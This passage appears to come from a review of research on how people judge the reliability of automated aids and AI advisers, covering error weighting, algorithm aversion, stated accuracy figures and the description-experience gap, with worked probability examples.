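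| 90% | 10 points | 20 | 53% | 94% |

People eventually reported most of the 10-point losses, but about half were still unreported after 40 cases. They missed many of the 5-point losses even after 100 cases. When the 75% reliable aid had not declined, they still reported a decline almost a third of the time.

Tan and colleagues define a detection threshold as the drop in reliability at which half the participants would have reported a decline. After 100 cases, the threshold was 2.5 points for the 75% reliable aid and 4.6 points for the 90% reliable one. They suggest that a good record makes people more inclined to dismiss early errors as chance.

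The threshold was lower for the poorer aid because people were readier to report a decline in it, even when nothing had changed. They were better at telling a real loss from no loss when the aid had started out more reliable. A 5-point loss multiplied the odds of a report by about 13 for the 90% reliable aid and by about 5 for the 75% reliable aid.

Simple statistics could explain much of this advantage. A 5-point drop in reliability raises the errors of a 90% reliable aid by half, from 10 to 15 in 100 cases, but raises those of a 75% reliable aid by only a fifth, from 25 to 30. If errors occur at random, the number in 100 cases typically varies by about 3 for the better aid and more than 4 for the poorer one. Five extra errors are therefore easier to detect in the better aid, whatever the user expects. Even an ideal observer would miss some 5-point drops, especially after learning the aid's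 usual reliability from only 60 cases.

Participants differed widely in how readily they pressed the button to report a decline in the aid's reliability. Under the model, if reliability stayed at 75%, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to report a decline would wrongly report one within 100 cases about 75% of the time, compared with 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined than average. All participants knew that a decline was possible and had been told to look for it. People who use an aid at work without such instructions, and who check fewer of its outputs, would probably take longer to notice the same decline.

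## Whether errors count for more than successes

Researchers often say that an automated aid's errors count for more than its successes. That can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | An error lowers the estimate more than a success raises it | Estimates before and after each outcome |
| Overweighting | An error lowers the estimate more than it warrants as evidence | The same estimates, and those of an ideal learner |
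| Avoidance | An error makes people less willing to use the aid, even if their estimate stays the same | Estimates and decisions from the same people |

Of the three claims, only asymmetry and overweighting concern how people estimate an aid's reliability, whereas avoidance concerns whether they depend on it. People can avoid an aid even when they have judged its reliability correctly. Many of the experiments measured trust, and a fall in trust is compatible with all three.

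### Why asymmetry proves little

As explained earlier, an error moves an ideal learner's estimate of a good aid further than a success does. If her real and imagined cases, including the latest one, add up to 20, her estimate changes as follows:

| Estimate beforehand | Fall after an error | Rise after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
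| 90% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 95% | 4.75 points | 0.25 points |

The unequal steps keep the estimate accurate. A 90% reliable aid has nine successes for every error, so at an estimate of 90% the small rises and the large falls cancel out. If a user instead raised her estimate by one point after each success and lowered it by the same amount after each error, she would add 90 points and subtract 10 over 100 cases, so her estimate would soon reach 100%. The same would happen, more slowly, with any less reliable aid that is right more than half the time. Someone who reacted equally to errors and successes would therefore eventually overestimate most of the aids that people use.

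Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated process with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. But participants may have already expected correct recommendations, in which case they would have learned little from each new one. This possibility limits what can be concluded from the study.

If people overweighted errors, their learning rate would be higher after errors than after successes. The delta rules that fitted many students in the ship experiments use one rate for both outcomes, which is mild evidence against overweighting, although none of the eight models compared had a separate rate for errors. The half-size updates that Biswas and colleagues measured also suggest that people update cautiously rather than overreact, at least over ten cases.

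*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimates separate learning rates after right and wrong answers. In its model, people learn how far to trust an AI in general and how much weight to give the confidence it displays. When the AI displayed too little confidence, the rate for general trust was 0.51 after a right answer and 0.14 after a wrong one, while the rate for the weight on displayed confidence was 0.04 after a right answer and 0.49 after a wrong one. When the AI displayed too much confidence, both patterns reversed. Participants seem to have learned most from whichever outcome was more informative. If they had a fixed tendency to overweight errors, both rates would have been higher after wrong answers in every case.

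### Expected perfection, memorable errors and easy cases

The best-known explanation for overweighting errors is that people expect machines to be perfect. It comes from *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002), which reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of military terrain, with help from either an automated aid or a human one. The students favored the automated aid in what they said but were more likely to disuse it. Disuse, as Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) use the term in *A Framework of Automation Use*, means using an aid too little. The 2002 report attributes the discrepancy to a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that automation does not err.

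Such a belief can produce a sharp reaction to an error without any overweighting. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid never errs, and otherwise considers every reliability equally plausible. A second user starts with a flat prior and no special belief in perfection. Both see 20 correct outputs and then two errors:

| | Believes in perfection | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 correct outputs | Almost 100% | 95.5% |
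| After the first error | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| After the second error | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The first error lowers the believer's estimate by about 9 points and the other user's by about 4, but they end up with the same estimate because the error rules out perfection and leaves the believer with only the flat part of her prior. High expectations alone can therefore explain a large drop, but not an underestimate. People may underestimate an aid because they think a machine either works or is broken. A user who believes this and sees one error has to conclude that the machine is broken, so she will badly underestimate an aid that is 95% reliable. It would be misleading to say that she overweighted the error, because her mistake was failing to consider that a machine could be mostly reliable.

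Memory offers a simpler explanation of why people might overweight errors. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Errors that are easy to notice and remember should therefore lower estimates of an aid's reliability the most.

A third explanation concerns errors on cases that the user finds easy. In two target-detection experiments from 2006, people whose aid failed on easy cases trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, than people whose aid failed only on difficult cases. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets missed no difficult ones. Its users therefore rejected its advice on the cases where it was most reliable, and their overall performance suffered.

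Their reasoning may still have been sensible. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be good or poor, with these error rates:

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 1% | 20% |
| Poor aid | 20% | 40% |

At first she should expect the aid to get 70% of difficult cases right. If it then fails on a difficult case, the probability that it is a poor aid rises to 67%, and her estimate of its accuracy on difficult cases falls to 67%. If it fails on an easy case, the probability that it is poor rises to 95%, and her estimate of its accuracy on difficult cases falls to 61%. The easy error is stronger evidence because a good aid would hardly ever make it. This reasoning works only if the same cases are difficult for the aid and for people. An aid that fails on easy targets and never on difficult ones breaks that assumption, and the 2006 participants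 would have needed separate records of its performance on easy and difficult cases to discover this. The experimenters recommended telling users what an aid's limits are.

A user's estimate should also depend on what she thinks caused an error, since an adviser that is trying to mislead her is likely to be wrong again. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Those whose assistant was always wrong rated the possibility that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as highly as the possibility that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). It had been instructed to do so. Two students could therefore see the same errors and reasonably draw different conclusions about the assistant's next answer.

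### Equal accuracy, different estimates

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) kept the number of errors constant and varied how easily people could recognize them. They used sentences that shoppers had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket. Earlier volunteers had sorted these sentences into three kinds:

- Easy sentences, which everyone classified correctly, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too".
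- Difficult sentences, which about 70–80% of people classified correctly.
- Impossible sentences, which about 40–60% classified correctly, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

Each of 225 participants then saw 30 sentences, each labeled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether each label was correct. Three invented classifiers each mislabeled 8 of the 30, but on different kinds of sentence. Two others made no errors, one on the same mixture of sentences and one on easy sentences only. Participants received no feedback, and at the end they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct.

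| Classifier | Actual accuracy | Labels participants accepted | Perceived accuracy | Expected if errors count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% | 47% |
| 8 errors on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% | 65% |
| 8 errors on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% | 75% |
| No errors, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| No errors, easy sentences | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% |

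The perceived accuracies of the three 73% classifiers differed significantly. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious errors come to mind more readily and so weigh more in the final judgment. But the column of accepted labels points to a different explanation. It shows how often participants thought the classifier was right as they went along, which is the accuracy they believed they were seeing.

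Participants whose classifier failed on easy sentences rejected about 11 labels on average. About 8 were on easy sentences, which matches the number of real errors, and the other 3 were correct labels on difficult or impossible sentences. By their own count, the classifier was right 64% of the time, close to their estimate of 66%. That estimate was 7 points below the classifier's actual accuracy because they mistook some correct labels for errors. They did not give the obvious errors extra weight.

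Participants' average estimate for the classifier that failed on difficult sentences was accurate by coincidence. They rejected only about 4 of the 10 labels on difficult sentences, although 8 were wrong, and they rejected about 2 correct labels on impossible sentences. The estimate matched the true figure only because it was somewhat lower than their own answers implied.

The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for errors that count double, r/(2 − r), to the share of labels that participants accepted. The results are close to participants' estimates for the two classifiers whose labels they accepted 86% and 89% of the time, but 19 points too low for the classifier with the most obvious errors. No other constant weight fits much better. To reproduce the estimates, an error would have to count about 0.9 times as much as a success when the errors were on easy sentences, and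 about 1.7 times as much when they were on impossible ones. If errors counted for more because they were memorable, the weight should be larger for the easy sentences.

Doubt is a more likely reason for the low estimates in the other groups. Several participants wrote that they had accepted a label whenever the sentence could have described either product. They may have remembered being unsure and later allowed for some errors. The attention checks could also have contributed, since they looked like ordinary items and instructed participants to answer "no". There were two checks, and people who saw the flawless classifier on easy sentences thought it had made 1.5 errors on average.

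The experiment is a limited test of how people treat machines. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels, so any expectation of perfect automation had little chance to influence them. Participants also had to judge every label, which probably made keeping count easier than it would be for someone using a classifier at work.

### False alarms and misses

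How much an error counts may depend on whether it is a false alarm or a miss. In the farm-vehicle experiment of 2006, trust was lower with misses, but estimates of reliability did not differ significantly, so the type of error seems to have affected people's attitude toward the aid more than their belief about its reliability. Other studies from that period found lower trust after false alarms.

The disagreement may arise partly because misses and false alarms are seldom equally noticeable. A user notices a false alarm but may never discover a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two equally noticeable for 68 people who used a collision-avoidance aid to monitor simulated drones. Trust then fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms. The second of the 2006 target-detection experiments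 had also found similar effects for both types of error.

What people did with the aid still depended on the type of error. Jackson and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which here means taking the aid's silence to mean that all is well. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms. Both differences were appropriate given the predictive values, and the farm-vehicle drivers' checking followed the same pattern. An experimenter who recorded only responses to alarms might report that false alarms make people use an aid less, and one who recorded only responses to silence might report the same of misses. Jackson and colleagues measured trust and behavior, so their results do not show whether estimates of reliability changed.

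What counts as an error can also be unclear. Short had people use an automated aid's snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, which was to close if at least 6 inches fell. If the aid forecast 4 inches and 6 fell, its advice was wrong. If it forecast 3 and 5 fell, it was off by the same amount, but keeping the school open was still the right decision. A user who counts every wrong forecast as an error will find more errors than an experimenter who counts only wrong decisions. Her estimate of the aid's reliability will look too low even if she gives each error its proper weight.

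Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which the aid's errors had different causes. In one, the aid was wrong because the weather is hard to predict, and in the other because its algorithm had miscalculated. Short thought users might forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily. But the experiments had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to one cause or the other, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about forgiveness. Participants reported high trust overall, and they trusted and depended on the aid more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. Still, they tended to depend on the 90% reliable aid less than they should have. Without numeric estimates from participants, this could equally be because they underestimated the aid's reliability or because they avoided using it.

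### The same error from a person and from a machine

The belief that people are harsh on machines comes largely from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after both make the same mistake.

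People who lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person are not necessarily biased. Suppose someone expects an algorithm to be right 90% of the time and a person 60% of the time, and gives each expectation as much weight as 10 observed cases. One error lowers the estimate for the algorithm by 8 points, to 82%, and the estimate for the person by 5 points, to 55%. If both expectations carry equal weight, identical records can never move the estimate for the person above the estimate for the algorithm. Rating the person higher after equally poor records is reasonable only for someone who gave less weight to their initial expectation of the algorithm.

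Choosing the human after seeing the algorithm win is harder to defend, because the records favored the algorithm. The study is good evidence that errors discourage people from using an algorithm, so it supports avoidance more directly than the other two claims. It is weaker evidence about estimation, and is compatible with overweighting but doesn't demonstrate it. Participants' confidence in the algorithm fell, so their beliefs probably changed, but confidence is not an estimate of how often something is right. The algorithm also forecast quantities, and since almost every such forecast is off by something, people have to judge the size of the errors rather than count them.

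The 2002 experiments with camouflaged soldiers also fit avoidance best, because students spoke well of the automated aid but used it too little. But even there, the students were generally biased toward relying on themselves, which would reduce their use of any aid.

Three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 people in the final samples, did not find the special penalty for machines. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers of a fictional chemical. They received advice from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague, and the experimenters described each adviser as more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, the seventh of ten recommendations was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for an applicant with heavy debts and no job. The error clearly lowered trust in two of the tasks and lowered it only slightly, if at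 all, in the loan task. Trust in the machines did not fall more than trust in the colleague in any of the tasks.

After the tenth case, people trusted the colleague more than the machines, by 6 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, whether or not they had seen an error. In the loan task, however, they thought the colleague and the machines were similarly reliable, so a researcher who had measured only trust would have been wrong about their reliability estimates.

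These results may differ from earlier ones because the human adviser was described as an expert colleague, whereas earlier experiments had often compared automation with a less experienced person. Participants also saw only one error in ten cases and received no feedback on their own decisions.

In 2026, Jones and colleagues reported an experiment in which a flawed record did count more against the machine than against a human. People discussed reasoning questions with an adviser, which was either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and in the fifth always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

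| Adviser | Adopted its answer after four correct conversations | Adopted its answer after two correct and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Participants rated advisers with the flawed record as wrong more often, whether the adviser was a human or a language model, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two. But only the language model lost much influence. This appears to support the older idea that people forgive humans more readily.

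There are reasons to doubt that reading. GPT-5 had more influence to lose, since people had adopted its answer in 83% of first-conversation disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the flawed record, it was still at least as persuasive as a human with the same record, so people were not avoiding it. The experimenters also called both "an advisor". Most people who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they gave in. The contrast between the two advisers may therefore have more to do with how they argued (GPT-5's messages were about four times as long) than with what people thought they were.

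### How much evidence for overweighting remains

People also underestimate aids that make no errors. In the loan task, participants who had heard that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, and had then seen ten sound recommendations, put its reliability at 86% on average. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants put a flawless classifier at 82% when some sentences were ambiguous. Overweighting errors can't explain these estimates, because the aids made none. Users may have doubted correct outputs, given cautious answers, or been unable to overestimate because the aid's record was already at the top of the scale. The same causes presumably operate when an aid makes errors, so they must account for part of the underestimation in those studies too.

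In the loan task, participants who saw the single bad recommendation gave a numeric estimate of 83%, about 4 points lower than those who did not. For an ideal learner, replacing one success with an error lowers the estimate by 1/(a + b + n), where *a* + *b* is the weight of the learner's prior and *n* is the number of cases seen. With ten cases, the drop is 5 points if the learner gives the advertised reliability the weight of 10 cases and 0.9 points if she gives it the weight of 100. A 4-point drop is therefore an overreaction only for someone who gave the advertised figure a lot of weight. The researchers excluded participants who had followed the bad recommendation exactly. These people may not have noticed the error, so excluding them probably made its average effect look larger.

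A few results suggest that people overweight errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.0 for an assistant that was always right, 5.6 for one that was always wrong, and 4.6 for one that was wrong half the time. If people used the scale evenly, the last average should have been 4.3 if errors and successes counted equally, or 4.7 if errors counted double. This is only weak evidence of overweighting, because each group had about 40 students and people may not use the scale evenly.

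The best remaining evidence that errors count for more than successes comes from Barg-Walkow and Rogers' 2015 study, in which a group told the aid's correct reliability still underestimated it, though faulty memory could also explain that result. On present evidence, people may give errors somewhat more weight than they deserve, but the large reactions that made the idea popular are mostly changes in whether people trust and choose the aid, not in how reliable they estimate it to be.

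## What people make of a stated accuracy they cannot check

Many users never find out which of an aid's verdicts were right, so they have to estimate its reliability from what they are told or what they already assumed.

### What people assume without a figure

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured these assumptions with transcripts of an American game show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two of them were lying. Participants read five transcripts and picked the contestant they believed in each. They then saw the picks of an AI that used OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and they could switch to its answers. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group, but participants never learned which.

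In every group, participants who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy thought on average that it had been right about three transcripts, or 60%. That was far too high for the worst AI and correct for the best one. In extra groups of 30, the researchers asked for the estimate before participants saw any of the AI's picks, and paid $1.50 for a correct answer. The average was again about three, so reading the picks doesn't seem to have changed people's estimates.

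An answer of "three" on a scale from 0 to 5 may not express a firm belief, since someone who vaguely thinks the AI is right more often than not would naturally choose it too. But three was a good guess about the AI in general, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers created the weaker versions by choosing mostly transcripts on which it had failed. Even with five transcripts chosen at random, it would have been right about one or none of them roughly 12% of the time. So a user can overestimate an aid on the cases in front of her and still have a sound idea of how it usually performs.

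Other participants learned the AI's score on the five transcripts before they decided whether to switch. The table gives the share of transcripts on which people switched, and how much their final answers improved on their first ones:

| AI's accuracy | Switched, no figure | Switched, figure given | Change in accuracy, no figure | Change in accuracy, figure given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
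| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When no accuracy was stated, people switched about equally often to all three AIs. Stating the accuracy reduced switching only when the figure was well below the 60% that people assumed. Even participants who knew that the AI had been right only once in five switched to it on 14% of transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have been right more often.

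### A figure close to what people assume

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested a stated accuracy closer to people's assumptions. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Each of 377 US residents saw photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then gave one of two messages, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate. Participants never saw the true ages.

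Before the task, 188 participants read that the AI was right on 76% of the faces, which was its actual accuracy, and that most people do worse. The other 189 read nothing about its accuracy. At the end, everyone estimated how often the AI had been right. The informed group's average estimate was 68.2% and the uninformed group's was 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The averages suggest that informed participants ignored the figure, but their individual estimates were more accurate. The mean absolute error was 13.8 points with the figure and 18.4 without it. Judging from the published standard deviations, that difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The averages and the absolute errors together show how much of the error came from each direction:

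| | No figure | Told "76%" |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| Part due to underestimates | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| Part due to overestimates | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The informed group had smaller errors in both directions. Smaller underestimates raised its average estimate by 2.9 points and smaller overestimates lowered it by 1.7, so the average rose by only 1.2 points.

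Still, about 30 of the 188 informed participants misestimated the AI's accuracy by more than 25 points. Some may have forgotten the stated figure, since the task took about 40 minutes, and others may not have believed it. Participants could also judge the AI by how often it agreed with them, which was on 62.5% of the faces. Someone who thought her own first answers were always right would have concluded that the AI was right 62.5% of the time, and someone who combined this impression with the stated 76% could have arrived at about 68%.

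The stated accuracy hardly changed how people used the advice. Both groups left their first answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. If a final answer above 50% counts as "over 21", the informed group classified 66.3% of the faces correctly and the uninformed group 66.1%, both much lower than the AI's accuracy.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy did matter somewhat. In one of the models that Kovach and colleagues fitted, people who estimated its accuracy 10 points higher gave its advice about 3 percentage points more weight, where the average weight was 34%. But the stated accuracy had raised the average estimate by only about 1 point, so it could hardly have affected behavior by changing people's estimates.

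Low estimates of the AI's accuracy explain only part of people's reluctance to follow it. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45% chance that someone is over 21 and then sees "More likely Over 21". If the AI's errors were unrelated to hers, its actual accuracy on people over and under 21 would justify raising her answer to about 69%. Even if she believed the AI was right only 67% of the time, she should raise it to 62%. Participants whose first answers were just below 50% raised them by only about 8 points on average. The ideal change is somewhat smaller than in this calculation because the AI and the participants tended to err on the same faces.

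### Which verdict people believed more

During the task, a message with each verdict gave the informed participants two more figures. When a person was over 21, the AI said so about 83% of the time, and when a person was under 21, it said so about 70% of the time. These are a hit rate and a correct rejection rate. The predictive values, which participants needed to decide how far to believe each verdict, were in the reverse order:

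| Verdict | Rate in the message | Predictive value | Informed group's estimate | Uninformed group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 21" | 83% | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| "Under 21" | 70% | 80% | 62% | 58% |

Both groups believed "Over 21" more than "Under 21". The gap between the two estimates was 8.7 points in the informed group and 6.8 in the uninformed group, which had seen no rates. Mistaking the rates for predictive values would also have led people to believe "Over 21" more, but it can explain little of the informed group's gap.

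The order may not reflect a mistake in reasoning, because nobody had told participants that exactly half the people were over 21. With rates of 83% and 70%, "Over 21" is the more reliable verdict whenever more than about 55% of the people are over 21. A participant who assumed 60% should have estimated predictive values of 81% for "Over 21" and 73% for "Under 21". Some participants may well have thought that most of the people were over 21, since the AI called 56% of the faces over 21 and participants' own first answers were often close to 100%.

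The uninformed group's estimates are also inconsistent with each other. An aid's overall accuracy is the average of its two predictive values, weighted by how often it gives each verdict, so it must lie between them. But this group put the AI's overall accuracy at 67%, higher than its estimate of either predictive value. Its members probably had only a rough impression of the AI and answered each question separately.

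The informed participants may not have seen the rates of 83% and 70% that the paper's main text describes, because a screenshot in its appendix shows the predictive values instead. The screenshot may come from a pilot session, since another screenshot lists a payment of $5 where the main text has $6. If participants did see the predictive values, they reversed the order of two figures that were on their screens throughout the task.

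The drone experiment by Du and colleagues is better evidence that a hit rate is hard to use. Each student was assigned one kind of accuracy figure and had to calculate it correctly from an example before starting. The figures then stayed on the screen throughout. When the more accurate detector was silent, it was right 97% of the time. Students who knew the predictive values left a silent detector unchecked in 91% of cases, compared with 80% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 60% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. The last group also had the lowest combined scores on the two tasks.

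These students understood the definition of their figures, so a misunderstanding of the terms is an unlikely explanation. The missing base rate is a more likely one. The kind of figure made a difference over 100 trials even though the students learned after every trial whether their response had been correct. It might matter even more to people who have only the figure to judge by.

### Percentages, frequencies, analogies and frames

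Some older evidence suggests that people's estimates depend on how an accuracy is worded, although two descriptions of the same accuracy should lead to the same estimate. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) had people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right about half the time, and the machine that advised the others was right 87% of the time. Some participants read the true figure, some read a false one of 70%, 60% or 50%, and some read none. Participants learned the correct answers for only three training reviews.

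People generally agreed with the machine less often when the stated accuracy was lower, but the decline was small. Even those who read "50%" agreed with it more often than those who read no figure, even though a machine that is right half the time on a two-choice question is no better than a coin toss. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% and no longer differed significantly from agreement without a figure.

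Reading "50%" probably did not raise people's estimates of the machine's accuracy, since people who had read nothing were unlikely to assume that it did worse than chance. Perhaps any number makes a machine look as if someone has tested it properly. The added words may have helped because people find frequencies easier to understand than percentages, or because the words made people think about what the percentage meant. Lai and Tan measured only agreement and accuracy, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

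In later experiments, stating an accuracy figure did not always make people accept more advice. Kovach and colleagues (2026) found no such effect with a figure of 76%. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports the same for a figure of 75%. Its 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the figure with an analogy. The analogy described the system as about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains, depending on the participant.

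Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly affected how often people agreed with the system, how often they switched to its recommendation, or how reliable and competent they rated it. People who read an analogy made fewer correct decisions (48%, compared with 54% and 55% in the other groups), but the reason is unclear. Participants' ratings of their own skill with numbers did not predict how much they relied on the system, so difficulty with percentages is probably not the main reason for the lack of effect. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw several analogies, which also did not lead them to rely on the system more appropriately.

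The participants' comments suggest why analogies can fail. Of the 57 people who disliked theirs, 14 said the percentage was enough and 14 did not know the thing used for comparison. Others knew it but disagreed about how reliable it was. One participant considered French trains highly efficient and so did not trust the comparison, while another did not believe weather forecasts and "thought the same of the system". A user who relies on an analogy replaces the stated number with her own estimate of something else, and that estimate may be less accurate than her interpretation of the number would have been.

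He and colleagues suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, people working without the system judged only 43% of the applications correctly. Another possibility is that participants already assumed an accuracy close to 75%. In the game-show experiment, stating a figure that matched people's expectations did not change their behavior, and in the experiment with faces, the uninformed group assumed an accuracy of 67%. He and colleagues did not ask for numeric estimates, so their data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

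An accuracy figure can also describe either success or failure. "Right 75% of the time" and "wrong 25% of the time" are equivalent, but the second wording draws attention to errors, and a listener might suspect that a speaker who mentions failures has a reason to warn her. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, compared positive and negative descriptions of a simulated self-driving system that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. Their abstract reports that trust was higher when the system was more reliable, and higher after false alarms than after misses, but it mentions no effect of the description. Each participant also completed 16 drives with the system, so they could judge it from experience as well as from the description.

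Words may be less useful than numbers. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, who told operators that an aid's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". These operators showed no sign of better trust or performance than operators in an earlier study who had been told nothing. The descriptions may not have helped because they were vague, or because they gave the hit rate, which was also the least useful kind of figure in the drone experiment.

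### When discounting a figure is reasonable

In the experiment with faces, stating the AI's 76% accuracy reduced the average error in participants' estimates by a quarter. This could mean that every informed participant moved a quarter of the way from their own guess to the stated figure, or that a quarter of them adopted the figure and the rest ignored it. In both cases, people relied mostly on their own guesses, although they had little evidence for them. They would have done better to accept the figure, because the researchers had nothing to sell and the AI was right about 76% of those faces. Outside the laboratory, users often don't know whether the source of a figure is disinterested or whether the figure is true for their own cases.

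Whoever states an aid's accuracy may benefit from exaggerating it. Suppose half the aids on a market are 90% reliable and half are 70% reliable. Two-thirds of makers report the truth, and the rest claim 90% regardless of their aid's reliability. Out of 600 aids, 300 are 90% reliable and another 100 are falsely advertised at 90%. A buyer who hears "90%" should therefore give the claim a 75% chance of being true and expect a reliability of 85%. She can trust a claim of 70%, because no maker in this market would understate an aid's reliability.

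A maker can also mislead buyers without stating anything false. If an aid that is 76% reliable goes through ten separate tests of 50 cases each, the best result will average about 85%. A maker who publishes only that result is reporting a real test, but a buyer who knows there may have been others should expect the aid's reliability to be lower than the published figure.

An honestly reported accuracy may also have been measured on cases other than the user's own. The AI in the game-show experiment was right about 56% of all the transcripts, but anyone who applied this figure to the group in which it was right only one time in five would have been badly misled. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided the problem by giving participants the AI's score on the transcripts they had read. Few users will receive such a specific figure, because someone must already know the correct answers to calculate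 it.

Even an accuracy figure measured on the right cases can be too high for those where the aid contradicts the user. Across all the faces, the AI was right 76% of the time, participants' first answers were right 62% of the time, and the two agreed 62.5% of the time. These numbers imply that the AI was right roughly 80% of the time when it agreed with the participant and 69% when it disagreed. A participant who estimated its accuracy at 68% was therefore 8 points too low for all the faces, but almost exactly right for those where she had to choose between its answer and her own.

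## When a stated figure meets the user's own experience

A user who reads that an aid is 90% accurate and then sees it make errors has two sources of evidence about its reliability. Research on gambling suggests that people treat described and experienced probabilities differently, even when the probabilities are equal.

### Rare errors, described and experienced

When people read that they can take $3 for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of nothing, most take the $3, even though the gamble is worth $3.20 on average. They choose as if they gave too much weight to the 20% chance of nothing. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared such people with others who read no odds and instead drew sample outcomes from each option for as long as they liked. Most of those who sampled chose the gamble.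 Rare outcomes influence choices more when people read about them than when they learn about them by sampling, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The description-experience gap was robust, though its size depended on the kind of gamble. Its largest cause was small samples, because many people stopped drawing before they had seen the rare outcome. Fox and Hadar had argued in 2006 that this sampling error explained the gap, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, looked for other causes. The pooled data partly support both views, because the gap shrank but did not disappear when sampling error was close to zero.

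Errors are the rare outcome with a good aid. If the description-experience gap applies, someone who has only read that an aid errs in 5% of cases would probably act as if errors were more common than that, while someone who has only watched the aid would probably act as if errors were rarer. After 10 cases with a 95% reliable aid, about 60% of users will have seen no errors.

This prediction conflicts with error overweighting, which would make experienced users too pessimistic. Both could still occur in the same group if users who have seen no errors expect too few and users who have seen one expect too many. The gap also concerns choices rather than estimates. A person can believe an aid errs in 5% of cases and still give that 5% too much weight when deciding whether to use it.

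Most experiments on automated aids can't test the prediction well, because the experimenter fixes the number of errors that every participant sees. This removes the sampling error that causes most of the gap.

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) compared description and experience directly in two experiments with software that detected phishing emails. Feedback brought both people's stated trust and their behavior closer in line with the detector's reliability. A description of its reliability affected only their stated trust. But Chen and colleagues present the result as extending the description-experience gap from rare events to common ones, so it doesn't show how people treat rare errors.

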